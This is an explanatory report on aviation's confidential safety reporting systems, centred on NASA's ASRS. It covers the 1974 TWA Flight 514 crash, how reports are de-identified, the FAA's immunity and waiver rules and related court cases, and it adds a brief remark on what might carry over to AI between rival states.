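# Confidential aviation safety reporting, the protection of safety data across borders, and what could carry over to AI

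## Why does aviation protect people who report mistakes?

In confidential safety reporting, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers report hazards and errors, including their own, to a body that promises to keep their identities secret. Usually, the authorities also promise not to use a report to punish an honest mistake. The United States has run a national system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), since 1976, and Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, counted twelve other countries with similar systems. International rules give related protection to accident investigation records and to the data that airlines and states collect to manage safety. An airline crash in Virginia in December 1974 led to the American system.

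### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was flying from Indianapolis to Washington when bad weather stopped landings at National Airport, and the captain diverted to Dulles. When the aircraft was at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles from Dulles, a controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. The captain said that 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and the first officer started down. That altitude was safe only much closer to the airport. The approach chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the way to Round Hill, a navigation point the aircraft had not yet reached. The captain noticed this figure during the descent and discussed it with the crew, but decided that the clearance allowed 1,800 feet. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, about 25 nautical miles short of the airport, and all 92 people aboard died.

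The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates such accidents, published its findings in November 1975. Its investigators had learned that about six weeks before the crash, another airline's crew had been cleared for the same approach, descended to 1,800 feet too early and landed safely. The crew realized only after landing, when they reviewed the chart, that they had been at that height some 25 miles out, before Round Hill. This was an incident, the aviation term for an event short of an accident that affects or could affect safety. The NTSB did not name the airline, but Hooey, who directed ASRS, identified it as United.

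The crew told their airline, which in January 1974 had started a programme that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and had promised not to punish anyone for what it learned that way. According to NTSB investigators, the airline asked several other pilots to read the chart, and each read it correctly. It also spoke to staff in the Dulles tower, who worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that regulates US aviation and employs the controllers. The airline's representative believed afterwards that controllers would in future give the clearance nearer the airport, at about 30 miles, and would watch such flights on radar when other work allowed. The airline saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA, but it sent its own crews a notice reminding them to check the other minimum altitudes before descending.

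The warning reached one FAA tower but never reached the pilots of other airlines. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), from NASA, which runs ASRS, attributes this to the lack of any system for passing such information between companies. That explanation is correct, but it omits that the FAA had known for years that pilots and controllers disagreed about what "cleared for the approach" permitted. TWA itself had written to the FAA in July 1970 and called the situation potentially disastrous, and the US Air Force had raised the same point. The FAA promised a study and cautioned its controllers in an internal notice, but the confusion persisted. The NTSB counted the FAA's slowness among the factors that contributed to the crash. In *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, former ASRS director Linda Connell adds that United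 had also told the FAA about its crews' confusion, and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

A reporting system alone would not have saved Flight 514, because somebody also had to act on the reports. But unlike the letters of 1970, the October report came from a crew who had made the mistake themselves, on the same approach where the next crew would make it, and who could explain what they had been thinking.

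### Why people keep quiet

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing testified that the FAA seldom received such accounts because pilots and controllers were too afraid of punishment to report unsafe conditions. The witnesses asked the FAA to set up a system that gave reporters immunity. The NTSB regretted that the October incident had not been open to "uninhibited reporting" and to an investigation that might have spread the lesson in time.

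The person best able to describe an error is often the person who made it. Radar can show that an aircraft was too low, but only the captain knows which part of the chart they were looking at. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, by Reynard, an earlier ASRS director, points out that accidents are a poor source of such knowledge. They are rare, the pilots are often dead, and survivors who admit an error may face ruinous liability. Incidents happen far more often and leave people alive to describe them. But the person who made the error has a licence and a job to lose, and if that person says nothing, the event may leave no trace. The American term for a report that is the only evidence of an event is "sole-source".

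Reynard blamed the disappointing yield of earlier reporting schemes, which went back to the 1940s, mainly on people's reluctance to confess to an authority that could punish them. The FAA soon met the same reluctance when it opened its own reporting programme in May 1975. It offered a limited waiver of discipline but, by AOPA's account, received no reports in six months. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the collection of reports the next year. Reynard found that in more than 70 per cent of reports from the first nineteen years of ASRS, somebody confessed to a human error.

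Many occurrences still go unreported because the people involved fear discipline from their managers or the regulator, according to a paper that a group of states, unions and industry bodies submitted to the 42nd Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. ICAO's secretariat cites the paper in *Just Culture Voluntary Safety Reporting and the State Safety Programme* (2026).

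### What needs protection, and from whom

Voluntary reports are the safety material most easily lost, because each exists only if somebody chooses to write it. States also require some reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, controllers, maintenance staff and others to report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours, and provides a voluntary channel for anything not on the list. Mandatory reporting also depends on trust. Reynard thought that mandatory systems might bring in more reports but less detailed ones, because people who doubt how the authorities will use a form fill in the blanks and add nothing more.

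Accident investigators compile their records differently. They collect cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and medical information, and they write down their own opinions about causes. A cockpit recorder runs whether or not the crew wants it to, but how frankly a surviving pilot or a controller speaks in an interview depends on their goodwill.

Airlines and states also gather data from operations in which nothing has gone wrong. Espinola, Costa and Maurino, in *Protection of Information from Safety Data Collection Systems*, sort the systems that routinely collect safety data into three categories: self-reporting, electronic capture and direct observation. Electronic capture means that airlines download and analyse flight data, while direct observation means that trained observers watch crews or controllers at work. Both record the small errors that people make and correct every day,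 such as dialling a wrong altitude or selecting a wrong frequency, so they show how crews recover as well as how they fail. A manager could also use this data to build a case against an employee. Espinola and colleagues wrote before ICAO had separate rules on safety management, and they found that its rules explicitly addressed use in court only for investigation records. Protection for the other material rested largely on agreements inside airlines and service providers, and nobody could be sure how far a court would respect them.

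Several bodies want this material, for different reasons:

- The regulator looks in it for hazards that need a new rule or procedure, but can also fine a pilot or suspend a licence.
- The safety investigator wants to know why an event happened and has no interest in punishing anyone. Its files are nonetheless attractive to everybody else on this list.
- The employer can retrain the reporter, or dismiss them. The European Union therefore suggests a clear separation between the department that handles reports and the rest of the company.
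- The prosecutor may see a crime in the same error, above all when people have died.
- The civil court has to decide who pays the injured and the bereaved, and an admission of error is useful evidence.
- The press can impose no penalty, but it can publish a name, and freedom-of-information laws may give it a way to the file.

A promise from one of these bodies does not bind the others. If the FAA declines to fine a pilot, it still cannot stop a bereaved family from suing or a foreign prosecutor from bringing charges. The European regulation generally bars proceedings over an inadvertent breach that the authorities learned of only through a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise. It leaves third parties' right to sue entirely to national law. Espinola and colleagues saw safety information increasingly appearing in disciplinary cases, enforcement and criminal trials.

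### Just culture

No state protects people from punishment for everything they report. Aviation usually sets the limits by the principle of "just culture", which the European regulation defines in law. Under that definition, front-line staff are not punished for acts, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but they can be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. The regulation's preamble sets a high threshold for losing protection: wilful misconduct, or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk together with a profound failure of professional care. A person also loses protection if they had a duty to report an occurrence, deliberately did not, and are then named in a colleague's report.

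When two trained crews make the same mistake, the chart and the wording of the clearance are more likely to be at fault than the crews. The October captain looked at the side view on the chart, saw 1,800 feet and overlooked the higher minimum for the earlier part of the route. The TWA crew later consulted the chart repeatedly and came to the same wrong conclusion, and the NTSB found that the side view omitted the earlier altitudes altogether. An employer who wanted to discipline the October crew could have called their mistake careless, since several colleagues later read the same chart correctly. Investigators could compare the two cases only because the October crew had felt safe enough to report their mistake.

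It is hard to say in advance where gross negligence begins. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a Lund University thesis, concluded that a single European understanding of the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is unrealistic. Pilots deciding whether to report must therefore guess how an employer, a regulator or a judge will classify what they did. ICAO's secretariat also finds that officials often mistake just culture for immunity, and that this misconception repeatedly hinders discussions of it between states.

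### Confidential and anonymous reports

A confidential report includes the reporter's name, which the recipient promises not to pass on, while an anonymous report omits it. United's 1974 programme accepted anonymous reports, which have the advantage that the reporter need not trust anyone. But they are a bad basis for an inquiry, because an analyst cannot phone an unknown pilot to ask what the controller said next. The pilot also cannot later prove that they filed a report, which matters wherever leniency depends on having reported.

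NASA combines the two. Its analysts know who the reporter is long enough to call with questions. They then detach the part of the form with the name on it, send it back, and keep no record of who reported. Reynard thought these calls were valuable in themselves, because they built rapport and both sides learned from them.

Removing a reporter's name may not be enough to protect them. European law distinguishes "disidentified" information, which lacks personal data such as names and addresses, from anonymised reports, which also omit the organisation's name and any other detail that could reveal who was involved. Somebody with a flight schedule could probably identify a crew from the airport, the runway and the date. But the airport and the runway were what a TWA pilot needed to know in November 1974. Anyone running a reporting system has to decide how much useful detail to remove to protect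 the reporter.

### ICAO, its Annexes and national law

An accident in one country may involve an airline from a second and a manufacturer from a third, so states coordinate their rules through ICAO, which they established by the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944. All 193 member states sit in its Assembly, and 36 of them form its Council, which adopts the technical rules. These rules fill 19 Annexes to the convention, including Annex 13 on accident investigation and Annex 19 on safety management. ICAO says it manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a new one typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption.

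States regard the uniform application of a standard as necessary and undertake to conform to it, whereas they regard a recommended practice as desirable and undertake only to try to follow it. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), a letter to member governments, describes standards as having "conditional binding force" because a state may depart from one if it notifies ICAO of the difference. The convention does not require notice of departures from recommended practices, though the Assembly has urged states to give it. According to the same letter, the Council adopted the amendment in June 2025 and gave governments until November to object. Silence counted as consent, and only a majority of states could have blocked the amendment. The Council set it to apply from 26 November 2026.

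An ICAO Annex does little for an individual pilot until a state acts on it. ICAO leaves each state to interpret and implement its rules as a sovereign responsibility, and the task list attached to the 2025 letter begins with finding the right national rule-making process and drafting changes to national law. The European regulation is one result of such work. Mexico instead used a national technical standard and an official circular to set up employee reporting programmes. ICAO's secretariat has observed cases in the Americas where airlines were willing to start protected reporting programmes but could not, because the legal basis was missing.

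All of these protections developed among airlines, unions, regulators and governments that shared an interest in safe flying, even when they disagreed about blame. Rival states building advanced AI may have no comparable interest in each other's safety, or may not believe that the other side has one. It is therefore an open question which of aviation's protections could work between them.

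## How does NASA handle a report without exposing the reporter?

In the late 1960s, the FAA invited pilots to report near midair collisions without fear of punishment, but the response was poor. The reporting programme it launched on 30 April 1975 also promised leniency and was also unsuccessful. The US nuclear regulator later asked Finlayson and Ims to find out whether ASRS could be a model for nuclear power stations. In *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (1983), they concluded that both FAA efforts had failed because pilots did not believe the agency enforcing the rules would overlook violations they admitted.

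Linda Connell told AOPA that the airline pilots' union would not accept the FAA as the recipient of the reports and that it proposed NASA instead. A group studying human error at NASA's Ames Research Center in California had already begun work on an anonymous reporting scheme. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 August 1975, three and a half months after the FAA's launch, so the FAA had decided to hand over the reports well before the end of the six unproductive months that Connell describes. NASA took over on 15 April 1976.

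### Who contributes what

NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* describes a three-way partnership. The FAA funds the system and waives fines and licence suspensions for reporters who meet its conditions. NASA receives and analyses the reports as an independent third party. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers submit the reports and learn from one another's experiences.

This design places a trusted intermediary, which has no power to punish, between the reporter and the regulator. The regulator pays the intermediary, a weakness that the agencies have addressed in several ways. The FAA reimburses NASA for the programme, but NASA itself paid for the director in order to assure independence (NASA, 2016). Finlayson and Ims found that the FAA's only role in management was a seat on an advisory committee, alongside pilots, manufacturers and others. Connell also thought it important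 that the rules named NASA as the recipient, rather than a third party of the FAA's choosing.

Most of the people who read the reports work for a contractor. The first contractor was Battelle, a research institute, which hired retired airline and military pilots, controllers, flight surgeons and aviation lawyers. By 2018 the contractor was Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, which had 28 full- and part-time staff on the work. Student pilots from San Jose State University helped with the first screening.

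The programme is cheap. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement*, a filing that federal agencies must make to keep collecting information from the public, puts the contract for processing reports at about $3 million a year, nearly all of it for labour. NASA expected up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year, and at that volume each costs about $24. Finlayson and Ims put the cost of the whole system at $1.5 million a year when it received about 100 reports a week, or nearly $290 each, unadjusted for inflation. NASA has kept the cost down partly by reading most reports only briefly.

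When NASA invited comments for that filing, some pilots feared cuts. Wiles reported in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that AOPA had been told it was a routine review. NASA received 640 comments, which it described as overwhelmingly supportive, and stated that the programme had "no foreseeable end-date". ASRS marked its fiftieth anniversary in April 2026 and was still publishing monthly figures that June.

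### From the form to the database

A reporter fills in a form with an identification strip at the top for their name, address, telephone numbers and the date and type of event. Below are boxes for facts such as the weather and the phase of flight, and a space to describe what happened. The first form, which the FAA attached to its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), included questions about why the reporter believed the event had happened and how to prevent another. NASA stamps each report with the date and time of receipt.

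Most reports now reach NASA through airlines. Of the 126,000 reports NASA expected each year, airlines would forward 107,100, or 85 per cent, from their own reporting programmes. Another 18,660 would arrive through NASA's website and 240 on paper. NASA tells the public that people trust ASRS because they report to NASA "rather than an employer", but in most cases the employer has received the report first. NASA can keep those reporters' names from the FAA and the public, but not from an airline that already has them.

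According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data to December 2023, two analysts screen each report within five working days. In the anniversary issue of its newsletter, NASA (2026) mentioned only one analyst per report, so the practice may have changed, or NASA may have simplified the description. The analysts look for urgent hazards. They also look for accidents and crimes, and reports of these leave the normal process at this stage. They do not look for violations of flight rules. Finlayson and Ims noted that NASA would not tell the FAA about any violation it found.

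The analysts give every report a broad category and combine reports about the same event, such as a pilot's and a controller's, into a single record. They then choose a small minority to analyse fully. AOPA reported in 2018 that about 7 per cent of reports reached the public database.

After any follow-up call to the reporter, NASA returns the identification strip, stamped as proof of filing. The magazine Flying reported that the strip is usually on its way back within 72 hours and that the office uses locked safes, alarms, secure telephones and bonded couriers. Until NASA sends the strip back, it has the reporter's name, which a thief or a careless employee could expose.

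In 1976 NASA kept slightly more information than it does now. For 45 days it held a record of each incident's date, time, place and type, but not the reporter's name. The FAA could ask whether anyone had reported a particular event, and if someone had, the waiver covered everyone involved. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) now requires reporters to prove that they filed. This is less generous to colleagues who did not file, but NASA no longer has to answer the FAA's questions about individual events.

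Once the strip is gone, the analyst removes anything else that could identify the people involved and codes the report by tagging it with standard terms for what happened and why. Finlayson and Ims counted up to 2,500 such terms, among them distraction, ambiguous procedures and equipment failure. The database also keeps the reporter's narrative, without the identifying details, because the importance of an event sometimes becomes clear only years later. A second check catches coding errors before the record enters the public database. NASA then destroys the paper and electronic originals. After that, no one could get the reporter's name from NASA's files through a court order or a break-in.

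### An invented example

The following report is fictitious, as are the airline and the airport where the event takes place.

> On Tuesday 3 March I was first officer on Northlake Air 418, an Embraer 175 from Denver to Carver Field. At 9.40 p.m., after we landed, Carver Tower told us to taxi on Delta and hold short of runway 31. The sign at Delta is behind a snowbank and the painted line has worn away. I read the instruction back correctly, but we rolled about 40 feet past the line before I saw landing lights and called "stop". A Cessna touched down in front of us. Captain Ruiz had just come back from two months of medical leave, and we had both been on duty for eleven hours.

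NASA's analysts write "ZZZ" in place of an airport's name and "XX" in place of a runway number. After de-identification, the report might read:

> I was first officer on an Embraer 175 arriving at ZZZ at night. After we landed, Tower told us to taxi and hold short of Runway XX. The sign at the taxiway was behind a snowbank and the painted line had worn away. I read the instruction back correctly, but we rolled past the line before I saw landing lights and called "stop". A light aircraft touched down in front of us. The Captain and I had both been on duty for eleven hours.

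The second version keeps the hidden sign, the worn paint, the darkness and the long day, which are enough for a lesson about taxiing in winter. But a pilot bound for Carver Field would not find the warning by searching the database for the airport's name. A researcher could not tell whether five such reports came from one bad junction or from five airports. The captain's medical leave may have mattered, but it was also removed because it would identify him to any colleague. Without the date and flight number, nobody could compare the account with radar or tower recordings. An analyst has to match the first officer's report with one from the tower before these details are removed.

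NASA recovers some of the lost value by giving different readers different versions of a report. The operator of Carver Field could receive an alert that named the airport and the taxiway but not the crew. In 2023, NASA sent a notice of this kind about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, and the airport agreed to repaint an "X", enlarge it, and move it closer to the runway edge.

The analysts sometimes leave place names in even the published narratives. NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), an issue of the newsletter, includes the story of a captain who lost navigation guidance while descending among mountains. It names Aspen airport and the approach procedure, because the story would be of little use to the next crew without them. In the same issue, a cargo jet crew describe an autopilot that pitched the nose down just before touchdown. The airport's name is replaced with "ZZZ",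 since this could have happened anywhere.

### What NASA publishes

By December 2023 ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports, 106,087 of them that year. In April 2026 NASA put the total at over 2.3 million and said it usually received more than 10,000 reports a month. It gave detailed figures for two months that spring, and both were lower, with 8,846 reports in February and 9,881 in April. Airline and air taxi pilots wrote about half of the April reports, controllers wrote 347, and mechanics wrote 281.

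NASA issues an alert when a report describes an immediate hazard. An Alert Bulletin gives time-critical information to whoever can fix the problem, often an airport manager or an FAA office, and a For Your Information Notice covers less urgent matters. NASA discusses some of both in a monthly conference call with the FAA and others. Its other output reaches a wider readership. The table combines the briefing's figures, which run to December 2023, with figures from the April 2026 anniversary newsletter.

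| Output | Who receives it | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Alert Bulletins and For Your Information Notices | Organizations able to correct a hazard | 7,436 by December 2023; over 8,150 by April 2026 |
| Quick Responses: analyses of an urgent safety question, usually within two to ten working days | Mostly government agencies and Congress | 145 by December 2023 |
| Search Requests: database searches by ASRS staff | Airlines, agencies, journalists and others | 7,632 by December 2023 |
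| CALLBACK: monthly newsletter with extracts from reports | Anyone | 555 issues by April 2026; typically over 1.5 million reads a year |
| Online database | Anyone | Over 420,000 searches between 2006 and April 2026 |
| Research studies | Agencies, industry and the public | 64 by December 2023 |

NASA issues few alerts relative to the number of reports it receives. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber, Funkhouser and colleagues, 1976) records 1,464 reports and 130 alert bulletins in the programme's first quarter, or one alert for every 11 reports. From 2014 to 2023 NASA issued about one for every 600. The rate has since risen, to one for every 190 reports in April 2026. Alerts may be rare because many reports describe a pilot's own mistake, which leaves nobody to alert, or repeat a problem the FAA already knows about. But the counts don't show how many hazards analysts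 missed in the reports they read only briefly.

The database partly makes up for this, because reports that looked trivial one at a time may reveal a pattern together. Since 2007, in a continuing study with the FAA, NASA has collected details of encounters with wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind another aircraft. The details include the spacing between the aircraft and the layout of the runways, and they allow a comparison across encounters that no single crew could supply.

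### What NASA cannot do

ASRS cannot order anyone to correct anything, so it depends on others to act on its alerts. Connell told AOPA that these alerts were "the closest thing to a recommendation" ASRS issued. She gave the example of pilots who reported blinding glare from the mirrors of an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert. ASRS sent out an alert, the reports also reached the state's energy commission, and the mirrors were eventually repositioned.

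That willingness varies. Billings and colleagues recorded replies to 108 of the first 130 bulletins and action on 70 of them. Some of the others may have needed no action, since an alert passes on a concern that NASA has not investigated. In 2023 a notice about taxiing procedures at Charlotte brought the reply that the airport already knew of the problem and that a ramp controller had given a crew wrong instructions. A later section takes up the harder question of whether all this makes flying safer.

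NASA does not verify the reports either, and many give one side of a dispute. One pilot in the June 2026 newsletter described lifting off just in time to clear a white pickup on the runway. An airport employee had allowed the driver onto the runway to look for a hubcap. The pilot blamed the airport and the driver, who said he had not heard the pilot's radio call. The whole account, including what the driver said, comes from the pilot. Nobody can use the number of reports to measure how often something happens, because people choose what to report.

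The programme does not cover accidents or crimes. The form reproduced in NASA (2021) has an instruction in capital letters not to report either on it. If someone does, NASA must send accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names still attached. Finlayson and Ims found that this rarely happened. But a crew cannot always tell whether an event counts as an accident. After the cargo jet's autopilot pitched it down, the jet bounced on the runway. The pilots and mechanics inspected it and found no damage, but serious structural damage would have made the same landing an accident.

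### Has anyone's identity leaked?

The FAA stated in its 2021 circular that there had been "no breach of confidentiality" under NASA's management. NASA made the same claim when the total had reached 1.4 million reports, and Finlayson and Ims had heard of no breach in the first 32,000. The record is impressive, but the evidence for it comes largely from the two agencies themselves. Finlayson and Ims relied on interviews with ASRS staff, the FAA's programme manager and the chairman of the advisory committee. A security group within that committee periodically inspected the system, which provided some outside check. Still, the record would not include leaks that nobody noticed or cases in which colleagues recognized a crew from a published story. The claim also covers only NASA's handling of the reports, not what happens inside the airlines that forward most of them.

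When someone requests files under the Freedom of Information Act, NASA uses the exemptions for internal deliberations and personal privacy to withhold anything that identifies a reporter. Safety material that companies share with the government by other routes needs separate protection. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 28 October 2026) describes an FAA order that generally exempts from disclosure what outside participants voluntarily give to the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry. The exemption does not cover information about possible crimes, falsification or reckless conduct, and the order does not replace ASRS.

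Aviation's size also helps protect reporters' identities. Finlayson and Ims pointed out that American pilots made tens of thousands of flights a day, so a report without names or places could have come from almost anyone. The country had 75 operating nuclear power plants, where the same few hundred people regularly ran the same controls. Finlayson and Ims still recommended a system like ASRS for the nuclear industry, but warned that anonymity would be harder to guarantee there. An engineer who read about an unusual valve failure might know at once which plant it was and who had been on shift.

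## What does the promise of immunity cover?

When a pilot reports a mistake to NASA, the FAA makes two promises, which people often confuse because both are called "immunity". The first is that the FAA will not use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, unless the information concerns an accident or a criminal offence. This protection is in a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25. The second promise, the sanction waiver, limits the penalty when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. It often does so from radar, a controller or another crew, and may then open a case without seeing any report. If the pilot has also reported the event to NASA and meets four conditions, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The waiver's terms are in an advisory circular, AC 00-46F.

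Because the FAA is barred from using the reports, a pilot loses nothing with the agency by admitting a violation to NASA. The waiver gives pilots a further reason to report, since it can spare them a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The FAA usually investigates because of information from other sources, according to Air Facts Journal. A pilot who has just broken a rule seldom knows whether anyone noticed, and has to file before finding out to qualify for the waiver.

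The two promises also differ in legal weight. The ban is a regulation, but the waiver is set out in a circular that states that its contents lack the force of law, and the FAA has changed the waiver's terms several times. Pilots can still raise the waiver as a defence before the NTSB, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, and then in the federal courts.

### The four conditions

In its current circular, the FAA treats the filing of a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude" that will tend to prevent future violations. It waives the penalty if:

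- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- the violation did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence;
- no FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation in the five years before the event; and
- the person proves that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

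The FAA can still make a finding of violation. The finding carries no fine or suspension, but it rules out another waiver for five years. A pilot may therefore file any number of reports, but can seldom count on the waiver twice in that period. The promise also covers only fines and suspensions. The circular does not mention revocation, the complete loss of a licence.

The FAA takes such findings seriously even when no penalty follows. In June 1994 Richard Merrell, a Northwest Airlines captain climbing out of Los Angeles, mistook an instruction to an American Airlines flight for his own. He read it back, but the controller did not hear him because the American pilot was transmitting at the same time. Merrell climbed above his assigned 17,000 feet and lost the required separation from other traffic. He reported the event in time, so the FAA waived the penalty, but it still pursued a finding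 of violation. The NTSB ruled for Merrell. The FAA appealed and won in the D.C. Circuit in *Garvey v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1999). It had argued that the NTSB's ruling would let pilots escape responsibility by claiming, without further proof, that they had misheard.

Most of the litigation over the waiver itself concerns the meaning of "inadvertent". On 31 July 1979, a Western Airlines Boeing 737 bound for Sheridan, Wyoming, landed at the wrong airport, in Buffalo. Neither pilot had flown to Sheridan before, and each thought the other had. The captain, Lowell Ferguson, had not noticed on the chart that their route crossed Buffalo, and he did not use the radio aids that would have identified the airport. He had over 12,000 hours of experience and no previous violations. Nobody suggested that he had meant to land at Buffalo, but in *Ferguson v. National Transp. Safety Bd* (1982)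 the Ninth Circuit upheld a 60-day suspension, because conduct can be reckless, and so not inadvertent, without being deliberate.

Rotor & Wing International's *When are Airmens' Actions Inadvertent?* recounts the court's example: a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude after misreading the instruments has acted inadvertently, but one who chose not to look at them has not. In August 2016 another appeals court applied this idea in favour of a pilot who had entered airspace that requires special authorization when his operator's authorization was no longer valid. The NTSB thought his failure to check it just before the flight was not inadvertent, but the court found no rule that required a pilot who knew of an authorization to keep confirming that it was current. Whether an omission counts as a choice therefore depends partly on which checks the rules require.

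### Four test cases

Suppose a private pilot misreads her map display and strays into the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Radar records the flight, and the FAA opens a case.

**She files on day 3.** If she has no finding against her in the past five years, she meets the conditions. The FAA never sees her report. It may use the radar data to find a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. She could still lose the waiver if she had not looked at the map. Shackelford's *NTSB Rejects ASRP Waiver Of Sanction For D.C. ADIZ Incursion*, a law firm article, describes a commercial pilot who flew in the restricted zone around Washington with his transponder set to a general code instead of the individual one required there. The FAA sought a 30-day suspension, and the NTSB refused him the waiver because it did not consider the violation inadvertent.

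**She files on day 15.** If a controller told her of the mistake by radio during the flight, she is five days late. If she first learned of it from an FAA letter on day 8, her ten days started then and she has filed in time, unless she should have been aware of it sooner. Before December 2011, the ten days always ran from the event itself. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* gives the example of a mechanic whose error came to light long afterwards, and who had no chance of a waiver under the old rule. The article also warned that nobody yet knew how strictly the FAA and the NTSB would read "should have been aware". If she files late, she loses only the waiver. The FAA still cannot use what she wrote, because the regulation sets no deadline.

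**She cuts through the airspace on purpose to save fuel.** She gets no waiver, even if she files promptly. The FAA cannot obtain her report unless it describes a crime, so it must prove its case from radar and other independent evidence. If it has no such evidence, she will escape any penalty, as she would have if she had not filed.

**She has an accident.** Suppose she collides with another aircraft in the controlled airspace. Neither promise applies, even if her mistake was innocent. Her report will reach the FAA with her name on it, and the FAA may use the information against her. She must also notify the NTSB separately, because sending a form to NASA does not fulfill that duty.

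### The dispute of 1979

The original waiver was much broader, because one report protected everyone involved in an incident, even people it did not name. Under the March 1976 circular, someone had to notify NASA within five days. The FAA could still act on independent evidence of reckless flying, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Its examples included deliberately buzzing people on the ground and knowingly flying a substantially overweight aircraft.

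When the FAA launched its own programme in 1975, it also protected those who had not reported anything, because it recognized that people might keep quiet for fear of getting somebody else into trouble. A controller, for example, could describe a pilot's mistake more freely if the report also protected the pilot.

Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, attacked this arrangement in a speech on 16 March 1979. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law journal article, recounts the dispute that followed. Bond wanted to keep the reports confidential but abolish the waiver, which he called "blanket immunity". "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. A violator could escape punishment for something done in public view, and at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they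 might have come close to a violation.

According to Bond, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but the waiver prevented another 116. He also said that enforcement actions against airlines and their staff had fallen by 22 per cent even though traffic had grown. He was prepared to see ASRS fail because he believed the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified.

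Pilots, controllers and business aviation groups objected at once, and some of them misunderstood the proposal. The president of the airline pilots' union warned that nobody would supply details from which the FAA could "build a case", although Bond had no plan to let the FAA see the reports. Eisenbraun attributes the confusion to deep distrust of the FAA. An ASRS study had recently contradicted the agency's projections of near midair collisions, and some critics suspected that the FAA wanted to weaken a source of embarrassing findings.

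Other objections concerned Bond's evidence. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, examined the cases that the waiver had supposedly blocked. About 28 per cent had stopped because the FAA had not asked NASA within the permitted 45 days whether anyone had filed a report, which a small administrative change could fix. In another 40 per cent, he found deficiencies in the FAA's equipment or procedures. John Winant, who chaired the ASRS advisory committee, presented a sample of the FAA's inquiries to NASA in 1978. Of about 3,300 inquiries, only 175 matched a report. In 21 of those cases the waiver did not apply and the FAA could have gone ahead, but its staff apparently did not know the rules.

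The two sides were measuring different things. Winant's figures show that few of the events the FAA asked about had led to a report. Bond's show that the waiver stopped about a quarter of potential cases against airline pilots. That is a substantial loss to an enforcement agency, even if Burton was right that better administration would have recovered some of it. Bond's claim that the FAA learned little from ASRS was weaker. Two pilots had reported that controllers at Las Vegas assigned them 3,500 feet over terrain where one of them learned the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. The FAA changed its procedures there after NASA passed on the warning.

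Burton's subcommittee held a hearing on 3 April, found Bond's answers unsatisfactory and asked him back. Bond instead offered to postpone the change and negotiate with the advisory committee. In June he signed a compromise circular, which took effect on 1 July 1979. The FAA kept the waiver, but only for people who filed a report, and they now had to prove they had filed. They had ten days to file instead of five. Anyone the FAA had found in violation since the programme began in 1975 was no longer eligible. The FAA had previously dropped a case when it learned of a report, but it would now complete its investigation and could record a violation. In return, the ban on using reports became a federal regulation.

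Ferguson landed at Buffalo 30 days after the new circular took effect. Unlike earlier versions, the circular did not mention reckless conduct, and his lawyers tried to use that omission to his advantage but failed. Until 1985, an earlier violation disqualified a person permanently. That year the FAA introduced the present five-year limit. The 1979 terms have otherwise largely survived.

### The airline programmes

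Most airline pilots now report first to their employer, under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). The company, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement to set up the program. In 2022 the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP)* counted over 900 such agreements and more than 100,000 reports a year. Repair stations and other aviation companies can also take part. Since January 2026, the FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management* (2026) has let a corporation that owns several operators cover all its employees with one agreement. These agreements protect individuals, so a company that wants leniency for its own violations must use a separate disclosure programme.

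A committee with one representative each from management, the employees and the FAA decides whether to accept a report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) calls for consensus, meaning a decision that each member can accept, even if it is nobody's first choice. If the members cannot agree on a report of an apparent violation, the FAA member decides. A 2018 law, reproduced in the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, requires the committee to start by presuming that a report qualifies.

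If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee who filed it. The committee may require training or counselling, and it excludes the report if the employee does not complete this satisfactorily. It also excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations, events outside the employee's job, and what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification.

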